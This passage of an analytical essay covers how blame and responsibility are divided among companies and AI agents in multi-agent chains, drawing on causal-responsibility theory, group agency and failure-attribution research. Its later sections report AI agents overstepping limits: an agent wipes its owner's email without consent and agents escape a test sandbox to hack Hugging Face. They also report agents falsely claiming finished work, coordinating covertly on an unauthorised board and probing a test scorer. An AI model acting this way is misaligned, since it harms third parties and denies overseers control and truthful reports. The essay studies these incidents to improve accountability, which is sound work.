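Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what a party knows. It is the average degree of responsibility the party's act would have across the situations the party considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

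The hospital case shows how far the two measures can differ. In the previous section, each party expects the others to omit their precautions independently, each 10% of the time. The table also shows the results if each party expects a rate of 90%, perhaps because the whole industry is careless about units.

| | Harm requires all four omissions | Any two omissions are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility of each party | 1 | 1/3 |
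| Degree of blame if each other party is 10% likely to omit its precaution | 0.001 | 0.257 |
| Degree of blame if each other party is 90% likely to omit its precaution | 0.729 | 0.392 |

When the harm requires all four omissions, each party's blame at the 10% figure is the one-in-a-thousand chance that the other three also omit their precautions. When two omissions are enough, there is a 24.3% chance that exactly one other party omits its precaution, giving the first party a score of 1. There is a 2.7% chance that two others do, for a score of 1/2, and a 0.1% chance that all three do, for a score of 1/3. The weighted average is about 0.257. Each party in the altered case therefore has less responsibility for what happened but, at the 10% figure, over 250 times as much blame for risking it, because fewer safeguards stand between its omission and the harm.

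Much of the dispute would therefore be about the 10% figure. Chockler and Halpern consider a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of this, his degree of blame is 0 relative to his actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs he should have had, his blame is high. Similarly, a tool provider that assumed its customers would be careful could be asked whether it had any grounds for the assumption. If its support desk had already received complaints about missing units, it could hardly keep using the 10% figure.

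### Dividing a group's blame

Sometimes each member of a group has an excuse that the group as a whole lacks. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the example of 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own restraint would make no difference, and he overfishes too. If we judge each fisherman only by what he could have changed on his own, his blame is close to zero, even though together they destroyed the lake's fish.

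Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first calculate the blame of the group. They compare what happened with what the group could have achieved by coordinating:

group blame = (fall in the probability of the harm) × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N

N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much weight cost receives. The group's blame is the highest value that any feasible form of coordination gives. The fishermen's blame is low if they have no common language, because coordinating is then very costly, and high if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. Software suppliers' blame would similarly depend on how hard it would have been to agree on a message format that requires a unit.

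They then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. Adding a party to a group may increase the group's blame, because a larger group can do more to prevent the harm. A party's share is the average increase it brings when the parties are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the blame of the whole group, renaming the parties doesn't change their shares, and if a party adds at least as much to every group in one situation as it does in another, its share in the first situation is at least as large as in the second.

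In the original hospital case, any party could have averted the harm. Suppose retraining the model would have cost 60% of N and the other three precautions almost nothing. The developer alone then has a group blame of 0.4, and any group that includes another party has a group blame of 1. The developer adds 0.4 if it comes first, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders, and otherwise adds nothing, so its share is 0.1. By the same method, the tool provider, the orchestrator's supplier and the hospital group each receive 0.3. The shares add up to 1, and the developer's is the smallest because its precaution was the most expensive.

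These shares add up to a fixed total, unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, but only because Friedenberg and Halpern made that a condition, which one can reject. They cite the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a delicious stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and cannot be divided among them. They think he would refuse to divide the total in at least some cases.

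An individual's blame can also rise when the group's blame falls. In another of their examples, five members of a seven-member committee vote against a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Under one member's beliefs about how well social pressure would work on the others, the group's blame is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073. If she thinks that pressure would work less well, the group's blame falls to about 0.317 but hers rises to about 0.079, because her own vote matters more when the group can do less.

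The results also depend on whose beliefs and costs go into the formula. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either those of the person being judged or those that society thinks she should have had, and this choice could easily matter more than the formula. A developer might claim that retraining costs 60% of N while the hospital claims 5%, and calculating the Shapley value doesn't show which figure is right.

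### Whether small contributions receive too much blame

A score of 1 is not a verdict of guilt, which is the obvious reply to critics who may find that score absurd for a company that merely left out the word "boxes". Chockler and Halpern state that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which moral judgment seems to require. In their example, President Truman was undoubtedly in part responsible for the deaths from the atomic bombs, but deciding whether he acted wrongly also requires asking what else he could have done. Thompson argues that an inquiry can hold people responsible for specific and substantial mistakes without holding any of them responsible for the whole disaster. The tool provider would then be responsible for publishing an ambiguous number, which is a modest fault however much harm followed.

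That reply seems right about blame, but the scores have other problems. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a case with three players in which the smallest responsible groups are the pair of players 1 and 3 and the pair of players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because each belongs to a responsible pair, even though player 3 belongs to both. The paper uses the Shapley value instead, which would give player 3 a share of 2/3 and each of the others 1/6. If players 1 and 2 were small suppliers and player 3 a large one, the small suppliers would have good reason to object to equal scores.

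The scores also depend on how the modeller describes the case. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her score is 1 if the modeller may consider a situation in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the modeller rules this out because his aim is perfect. In a dispute between companies, each side would presumably hire an expert to defend the model that gave it the lower score. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal or typical, which is known to affect what people call a cause. This might count against a hospital that switched off a check most hospitals keep, but it might also favour the company that omitted units if the whole industry omits them.

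### Blame for the nearest human

Another worry is that, in practice, personal responsibility falls on whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology instead.

Porter and colleagues note that keeping a human in the loop is one practical answer to responsibility gaps, but that the nearest operator can then unfairly take the blame for malfunctions she had little control over or knowledge of. They cite concerns about this in the car industry, defence and healthcare.

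Suppose the hospital group had kept its approval step but had one pharmacist approve 400 orders a night on a screen that showed only a number, and she approved the order for 500. Her approval was decisive, so her degree of responsibility is 1, and her name is on the record. But she could not see that the unit was missing, and she did not have time to telephone the wholesaler about every order. Her ignorance reduces her blame under Chockler and Halpern's measure, and so does the time that checking would have taken under Friedenberg and Halpern's formula. Thompson would hold the managers responsible under his standard for ignorance, because anyone who gives one person 400 orders a night should know that she will miss some mistakes.

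Defenders of personal responsibility can therefore say that blaming the pharmacist misapplies their view. Porter and colleagues call it scapegoating to punish someone for failing in her role when she does not meet the other conditions for blame. They think the solution is to keep causation and blame separate. They disagree with an NHS England document that advises patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because they argue that nobody could work out how the harm came about without it.

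This is a good answer to the charge that the view is unfair in principle. It helps the pharmacist less, because the people who judge her may misapply the conditions, and her employer would benefit if they did. The hospital group could partly protect her by recording what the screen showed her and how long she had for each order, so that an investigator could tell whether she had any real chance to refuse it.

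## The view that the group as a whole should answer

An organisation may have done something seriously wrong even if the people working for it each did only a little wrong. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, uses Pettit's example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company running it was extremely sloppy about safety. But the law focused on individual liability, and nobody was found legally responsible to an extent that seemed to match the deaths. List thinks the company itself should have answered for them, whatever its employees also had to answer for.

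### When a group is an agent

List and Pettit argued in *Group agency* (2011) that companies, churches and states really are agents, over and above the people who compose them. An agent in this sense represents how the world is, has a goal, and can pursue that goal in light of the representation. List points out that even a thermostat can meet these conditions, since it registers the room's temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off to reach it.

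The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that groups have beliefs only in a metaphorical sense. In his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. List partly agrees, because the working class is probably too loosely organised to be an agent, as are the pedestrians in a stampede. Even people who cooperate, such as strikers or friends carrying a sofa downstairs, usually remain separate agents. But economists explain what a firm does by treating the firm itself as having beliefs and wanting profits, and scholars of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union in the same way. List argues that if a science cannot explain something's behaviour without a certain property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real, as it is with gravity. The matter is not settled, and in *The Intentional Synchronization of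 Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on Michael Tomasello's work on the evolution of human morality.

### A purchase that most of the agents would reject

A group's answer to a question can't always be the answer that most of its members give, which makes Quinton's view harder to defend. The discursive dilemma, the voting puzzle behind Pettit's example of the committee that cut pay, shows why. Suppose the hospital group's purchasing system has three agents, each from a different company, and a second wholesaler offers a substitute for a medicine. The system should buy the substitute if and only if stocks will run out before the next delivery and the substitute is safe for the same patients. The agents vote on each condition, and the system works out the decision from the results.

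| | Will stocks run out? | Is the substitute safe? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so the system buys the substitute. A direct vote on the purchase would have gone two to one against. The system could follow the direct vote instead, but then its records would show that stocks were running out, that the substitute was safe and that the system should not buy it, which breaks its own rule. To stay consistent, the system has to overrule the majority on at least one of the three questions. List reports that, in general, a group that decides democratically on several logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on all of them and remain consistent.

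The system's decision still depends on the agents' views, but not only on their views about the purchase. Suppose agent B had agreed with agent C that stocks would last and the substitute was safe. The agents would still be two to one against buying, but the system would not buy, because the first condition would fail. An investigator who knew only how each agent would vote on the purchase could not work out what the system would do.

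If the substitute then harms patients, the suppliers of agents B and C can both show that their agents opposed buying it. List argues from such cases that there is no general way to divide a group's responsibility among its members. That conclusion is less troubling for software than for a committee, because somebody chose to count votes on the conditions instead of the purchase. List accepts that individuals can be responsible for designing how a group decides. A hospital manager who accepted that voting rule without testing it may be more responsible than any of the three suppliers.

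### Which groups can bear responsibility

A dog has goals and acts on them, but nobody thinks it is morally responsible for what it does. List therefore holds that agency is not enough for responsibility. A responsible party must also have the usual knowledge and control, and be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgments.

A company can meet this condition through its procedures, for example by having an ethics committee that can stop a project. Pettit argues more briefly in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations can bear responsibility for their actions because they are "conversable", which roughly means that one can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back.

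Having a group to hold to account would often be convenient, but List warns that this does not show that the group is responsible. A hurricane does not become responsible for the damage it causes just because no human is. His conditions also create a difficulty with the ferry company, since a badly run firm may have no working procedure for judging its own conduct, and it would then escape responsibility because it was badly run. List's answer is to grant powerful organisations a charter or an operating licence only if they first show that they meet the conditions. A ferry company that fell short would never have been allowed to run ferries.

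### List's proposal for high-stakes AI

List (2021) applies the same conditions to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He describes a company as a sort of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, so if companies can be responsible, machines could in principle be responsible too. He does not claim that any existing machine qualifies. Current language models can produce a fluent justification for almost anything they do, which resembles being conversable. But List also requires the judgment to guide the choice, and a justification composed afterwards is poor evidence that it did.

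List does not think unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer. But he compares the makers of a highly autonomous system to parents, who shape their children but do not normally answer for what they do as adults. This comparison favors companies, which have more control than parents do because they can retrain or withdraw a product.

He proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems themselves can bear responsibility or a legal representative takes it on in full. Assets, guarantees or insurance may have to back either arrangement. He also discusses a recorder, like an aircraft's, from which investigators could reconstruct a system's decisions. If people still want to use a system that can't realistically be made responsible, he suggests strict liability for its owners or operators, who would have to pay whether or not they had been careless.

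*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This second objection seems right about blame. If the hospital group signed a contract to pay for everything its suppliers' agents did, it would not be to blame for a stock tool that left out the units just because it had signed. But the contract might be enough for patients who want compensation.

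### The comparison with company law

Tomašev and colleagues find accountability hard to track in large multi-agent systems, but they think the law already offers a model for collectives of agents. They argue that company law assigns liability to the firm as a single legal entity rather than to its individual employees. They conclude that the problem is tractable if somebody creates similar legal and technical structures for agents.

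This simplifies the law, since in England and the United States, for example, an employee who carelessly injures someone is usually liable as well. Injured people mostly sue the employer because it has more money. The comparison still holds because the victim has a defendant who can pay.

This view works best when one company runs all the agents, because the group is then a firm that already exists. A firm has a constitution that sets out who decides and how, its own assets, an entry in a public register, and officers who act for it. A chain that agents of unrelated firms assemble at run time has none of these. In the original hospital case, the orchestrator might have picked the stock tool from a directory, and the chain might have lasted forty seconds. By the time the medicine ran out, there would be no group left to fine or ban, and the same components could later form an identical chain.

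The AI agents form one group and the companies behind them form another, though the two are easy to confuse. While the AI agents are running, they have something like a common goal, because the orchestrator holds the pharmacist's request and assigns work to fulfil it. If a thermostat is an agent, this group may well be one too. But it owns nothing, and it probably cannot make moral judgments that guide what it does. The companies have money and employ people who can make such judgments, but they have no common goal and no procedure for deciding anything together. Company law can hold a firm responsible as a whole because the firm has both a common goal and money.

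Tomašev and colleagues themselves distinguish between agents that form a group, as people do in a corporation, and agents that interact as people do in a financial market. Company law is a model only for the first kind. The thirty hospital groups whose agents emptied a warehouse were separate buyers in a market, much like List's pedestrians. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that if a random collection of people is responsible for something, each member would seem to be responsible too, but that this does not follow for an organised group. Blaming the thirty buyers collectively would therefore mean blaming each of them, even though each had placed a sensible order.

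### What a chain of companies would have to add

Before the companies could answer for a harm as a group, somebody would have to decide which companies belong to it. The wholesaler in the hospital case took the order through a form that listed quantities in vials, and it is unclear whether this makes it a member. The rules would also have to cover companies that leave before a claim arrives. One workable version would tie membership to a platform, so that every company listing a service there accepts the same terms and the group outlasts any single chain. Operators would probably welcome this. A large developer whose model runs in thousands of chains would have much less reason to agree, because it would share liability for the mistakes of companies it had never heard of. Everyone would also have to trust whoever ran the platform, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests might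 capture central infrastructure of this kind.

The group would also need money. Suppose one order in a million leads to a $10 million shortage. A common fund would have to collect an average of $10 per order to cover it. If the four parties paid equally, a tool provider that charged one cent per query would owe $2.50 per order, or 250 times its price. Most of the money would therefore have to come from the hospitals, which are also among the likely victims. After a thousand orders the fund would hold only $10,000, so someone would have to put up capital or buy insurance before the first order.

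Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, its bond would go to the harmed party or an insurance pool. This would help when fault is clear. In the hospital case, however, the four parties would dispute whether anyone was negligent, so the patients could wait a long time for the money.

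Someone would also have to represent the group. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have an identifier tied to its legal owner. Patients could use it to find out who owned each agent, but not who could act for all the owners. The orchestrator's supplier is a natural candidate, because its software connects the others. It could receive complaints and pay claims, but it could not make the developer retrain a model or the tool provider add units, so it would lack the control that List requires. The members could give it that power by contract, though a developer is unlikely to let a small software firm decide how it trains its models. If the hospital group became the representative instead, one company would in effect be liable for the whole chain, and there would be little need to create a group.

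The patients would gain the most from such a group but would not be asked to sign an agreement. Suppliers would probably join only if a large customer refused to buy from them otherwise, or if a regulator made membership a condition of a licence, much as List proposes for high-stakes systems.

### Whether the members would escape

Thompson's objection to blaming only an organisation also applies to a chain of suppliers, because group liability could hide which of them was careless. The suppliers might also set up a group with very little money to limit their losses. List also does not want anyone to escape punishment for a harmful decision by saying "the algorithm did it".

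His reply is that a group's responsibility does not replace that of its members. People remain responsible for what they knowingly and voluntarily did to authorise the group's decisions, carry them out or design its organisation. This includes the manager who switched off the approval step. The hospital group may also be responsible for letting one manager remove a safety check without anybody asking why. These are separate faults, so blaming the hospital group does not reduce the manager's blame.

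This answers the objection about blame, but the members could still escape paying. Suppose the companies' common fund held $2 million and the members, like shareholders in most companies, could lose only what they had paid in. The patients and hospitals would be $8 million short, even if the developer could easily afford the difference. The rules could instead require the members to cover any shortfall, perhaps split according to the Shapley value. That would protect the victims much better, but it would give the richest companies even less reason to join.

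## Whether a failure can be traced to the party that caused it

Somebody must find out what each party did before they can split a loss by the Shapley value or blame a manager for switching off a check. The hospital example included those facts, but a real hospital would start with an empty shelf, a delivery note for 50 boxes, and records scattered across several companies. Engineers use the term failure attribution for working out which agent, step or party produced a failure. Doing this by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models.

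### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 logs of multi-agent systems failing to answer a question. For 126 of the logs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents to suit the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a system of five agents that engineers had designed by hand. The Magentic-One logs average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the rest.

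The test needed one correct answer per log, so Zhang and colleagues defined a "decisive error". An agent's mistake is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to follow on correctly. If a log contains several decisive errors, the correct answer is the agent and step of the earliest one.

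Three experts in AI agents divided the logs among themselves and recorded which agent caused each failure, at which step, and why. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, and discussed these until all three agreed. They then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three methods, mainly with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The first method was best at identifying the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy, and the second was best at identifying the step where the mistake occurred, with 14.2%. Random guesses would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%, so GPT-4o helped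 somewhat in identifying the agent but very little in identifying the step. In the longest logs, of more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the step.

The methods were more useful when applied to many failures together. All three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error in Magentic-One. That could help a company decide which agent to repair, but the hospital's patients need an explanation of a single accident.

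### How far the results of 2026 close the gap

Scores have since risen a lot. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps used the results or instructions of earlier steps. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects before choosing one. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in the table at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA chose step 16, as the human experts had.

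In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) instead shorten the log before a model reads it. Starting from the final result, they use handoffs between agents and recurring numbers or phrases to find the steps that contributed to it, and keep only those. They also tested ten earlier methods under the same conditions, but not DeFA.

| Logs | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best 2025 method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
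| Who&When | CoLFA | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA, averaging 156 steps | CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The gap has narrowed, partly because models have improved, but it has not closed. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log at once, as Zhang and colleagues had done with earlier models in 2025, it correctly identified the responsible agent 65.8% of the time and the responsible step 28.3% of the time. The comparison is inexact because Luo and colleagues always gave the model the correct answer to the original question, whereas Zhang and colleagues did so in only half of their tests.

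Long logs are still the main weakness. On the Magentic-One logs, none of the methods that Luo and colleagues tested found the faulty step more than 36.2% of the time. Both teams were also testing their own methods. Even if their figures hold up elsewhere, DeFA identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the Who&When cases, which is far too often to rely on it when deciding who owes $10 million.

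DeFA did better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it identified the correct agent in 85.4% of 89 logs and the correct step in 80.3% of 300. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers produced its 12,326 failed runs by planting one error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that then failed. This makes the cause of each failure much more certain than an expert's opinion does.

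Planted errors can be easy to spot from superficial cues. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that judged each step by its words alone, without seeing the task or the other steps. Two of the text-based agent systems in Who&When Pro record the agent's reasoning. The classifier found the planted error in all 311 logs from one of them and in 95.2% of 3,276 logs from the other. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the planted error, so picking the last step with reasoning would identify the error 99.7% of the time.

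Models that Xu and Gao trained on the answers learned this shortcut. They scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. General-purpose models without that training lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues did not train their models on the answers either, so the audit does not show that DeFA's score is spurious. But results on planted errors may not carry over to errors that occur naturally. On a different benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones.

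*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) raises a similar concern about where the labelled step tends to be in the log, so it measures a method by how much it improves on a guess based on position alone.

### When the experts disagree

More accurate models will not help much if experts cannot agree on which steps were faulty. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One source of disagreement is how the agents should have approached the task. An analyst who thinks they should have searched the web first will fault a step that looks fine to one who would have started by writing code.

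In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated models by giving no credit for reasonable answers that differed from the official one. When they asked a model the same question several times, its answers reflected several of the experts' views. An engineer can use more than one of these answers, since she can repair two steps instead of one. A court would still have to decide which expert was right about how the agents should have worked. For example, it could not determine from a log whether an orchestrator ought to check for units.

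Other disagreements are about cause and effect, and rerunning the system could settle some of them. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone reading a finished log cannot tell whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier state, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue.

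Restoring a system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and compared restored copies with the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, the copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and when tools failed 20% of the time, they diverged in 20. The copies of each state still agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The copies diverged from the original because the saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

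No AI model took part in that experiment, and a model that another company hosts may be impossible to rerun exactly. To reproduce the hospital's order, an investigator would need the stock database as it stood that night, the same version of the model, and help from every company that supplied a part.

### From a faulty step to a responsible party

Even a method that always found the faulty step could point to the wrong company. In the hospital case, the last faulty step is the order for 500 vials. An investigator who stopped there would blame the developer, because its model guessed the unit. The rule behind Who&When selects the earliest decisive error, which here is the stock tool's output of "500". But correcting any one of the four omissions would have averted the shortage, so the rule selects the tool provider's only because it came first in the log. Coming first does not make the provider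 more to blame than the other parties, though the rule is a sensible way to give each log a single label.

The rule might not lead to the tool provider either. In Luo and colleagues' version of the task, a tool's output belongs to the step of the agent that called it, and the method can only name agents. Several of the decisions that deserve blame would not appear in the log of that night, because the hospital group switched off the approval step and the developer made its decisions about training before the run began.

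*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether records allow an investigator to distinguish a failure's origin, activation, first visible deviation, later symptoms and final outcome. In the hospital example, these might be the missing unit, the guess that 500 meant vials, the order for too few boxes, the emptying shelf and the postponed operations. No single company's log would cover all five stages, because the tool provider would have evidence of the missing unit, the developer would have evidence of the guess if it hosts the model, and the wholesaler and the hospital group would have the rest.

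An investigator also has to trace an agent to the companies behind it, and the name "Agent 3" in a log doesn't identify any of them.

### An experiment with owners, providers and strangers

An experiment in February 2026 showed that responsibility can remain disputed even when the facts are clear. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model memory, tools and messaging accounts. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, where it could execute commands and edit files, including its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers wrote to the agents by email and on Discord, and many tried to make them misbehave.

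Shapira and colleagues call an agent's operator its owner, the model's developer the provider, and anyone else who talked to the agent a non-owner.

In the first of the eleven cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, a non-owner asked an agent to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped out its owner's email setup without the owner's knowledge or consent. It did not properly check that the secret was gone.

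Shapira and colleagues published the full Discord conversations, so the sequence of events is fairly clear. They still list five candidates for blame, without choosing among them: the non-owner who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the provider whose training left the model open to this kind of persuasion. They conclude that, with current designs, people can neither clearly assign responsibility for what such agents do nor enforce it.

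That conclusion is a little too pessimistic about this case. If current AI systems cannot bear responsibility, as Porter and colleagues assume, the agent is not responsible. The other four parties can all be responsible for different things, and the non-owner's request was deliberate. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because the agents had unusually wide permissions and the researchers were trying to make them fail. It does show that people can have a complete record and still disagree about what each party should have done.

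The agents also produced misleading evidence. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the machine's state showed that it had not. One agent mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for messages from a second copy of itself. Two others correctly judged an email to be fraudulent, but both relied on a Discord account that the sender claimed to have compromised, so an investigator could not treat their judgments as independent.

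In another case, a non-owner planted a set of rules in an agent's memory through a link and could keep editing them. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had later caused damage, its owner might never have heard of the person who wrote the rules.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident in July 2026 showed how long it can take to find out whose agents caused damage. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, its agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI discovered who was behind it on July 20. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on July 21, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

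| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 7 |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this | 8 |
| August 26 | Independent investigators publish their findings | 44 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), it did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until the week after it disclosed the intrusion. ACS's *OpenAI agent goes rogue in unprecedented hack* reports that OpenAI's investigators made the connection while Hugging Face was still working out which data the attack had affected. If OpenAI had not investigated, or had not shared what it found, Hugging Face might have waited much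 longer to find out.

Working out what the agents had done took several more weeks and required access to OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and published their account as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

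OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of tasks, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. The recipients often delegated parts of these tasks to other agents. In a sample of 30 agents' runs, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

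The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI said that the models had been looking for secret information to cheat with on the test. METR concluded that the models seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than trying to steal the answers.

The work was divided among 700 agents, but the responsible company was easy to find because all of them belonged to OpenAI, which took responsibility. According to ACS, Hugging Face chose to collaborate with OpenAI instead of blaming it. If the agents had belonged to thirty companies, the investigators would have needed an invitation from each one, and any refusal could have left a gap in their account.

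Thompson's original problem still applies within OpenAI, where people decided how to run the test. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in The Korea Times, objected to describing the attack as an AI agent acting on its own, because this eases some of the pressure on the company. He pointed out that switching off particular safeguards was a human decision. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in the same article, said that the system did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both could be right, since somebody could be to blame for the conditions that allowed the attack even if nobody ordered it.

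Shivam reports that OpenAI's inquiry found agents had been leaving notes for one another since training runs in May. Blame depends more on who at OpenAI knew about the notes before July, or should have known, than on which agent set up the message board.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the most serious ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents involving agents from major developers, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. This access would help them find causes that precede the log,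 such as how a model was trained to respond when a task seems impossible.

### Identifiers, signed delegations and shared logs

Investigators could trace failures more easily if agents left better evidence. Shapira and colleagues review several proposals for this. For example, Shavit and colleagues propose giving each agent a unique identifier that leads back to a human principal, and Chan and colleagues propose shared protocols that link an agent's actions to an identity. Shapira and colleagues also note that the American standards agency NIST named agent identity and authorisation as priorities in February 2026.

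An identifier tied to a legal owner would work like a car's number plate. If Hugging Face could have read one on the agents that broke in, it would not have had to wait for OpenAI. But an identifier only helps if the agent presents it, and agents that have escaped from a test environment may not. The registered owner might also be a company with no assets, or might have bought the agent from someone else. In the hospital case, identifiers would lead quickly to the four parties but would not show which of them had been careless.

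People need verified identities too. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, somebody impersonated an agent's owner. If an agent accepts a display name as proof of identity, its log will record the impersonator's commands as the owner's.

A signed record of delegation would show who asked whom to do what. Each time one agent passed a task to another, it would attach a statement of the task, its limits and who had authorised it. A cryptographic signature would make it difficult to alter the statement or deny having sent it. The receiving agent would add its own statement before passing anything on, so an investigator could follow the task back to its source.

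This would have helped with the wiped email setup, because the record would have shown that the request came from somebody without the owner's authority. Software that checked the record before acting could have refused the request. The record would help less with the hospital's order, where every party had the authority to do what it did. The signatures would prove that the tool returned "500" and that the orchestrator passed it on, but they would not show whether anybody should have noticed the missing unit. OpenAI's agents would also have been unlikely to sign their delegations properly on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

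Shared logs would combine the evidence that each company now keeps separately. Better logs seem to help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark whose logs include what each agent received as well as what it produced, and *TelemetrySuffBench* cites gains of up to 76.5% from using these full records. But agents sometimes report work they have not done, so the log should record what changed on the machine or in the database, not just the agent's description of it.

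*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* distinguishes a record good enough to replay a decision from one good enough to judge it. To judge a decision, an investigator would also want to know whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the task, and whether a person should have stepped in. The paper lists six groups of information that a good record should contain. A system that follows fixed rules supplies five of them almost automatically, whereas a system of agents supplies none in full, because the decision and the evidence are spread across several components. This is one author's conceptual analysis, not a measurement, but it fits the hospital case, where the reason for switching off the approval step, if anyone wrote it down, would be in a manager's email.

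### Who may read the logs

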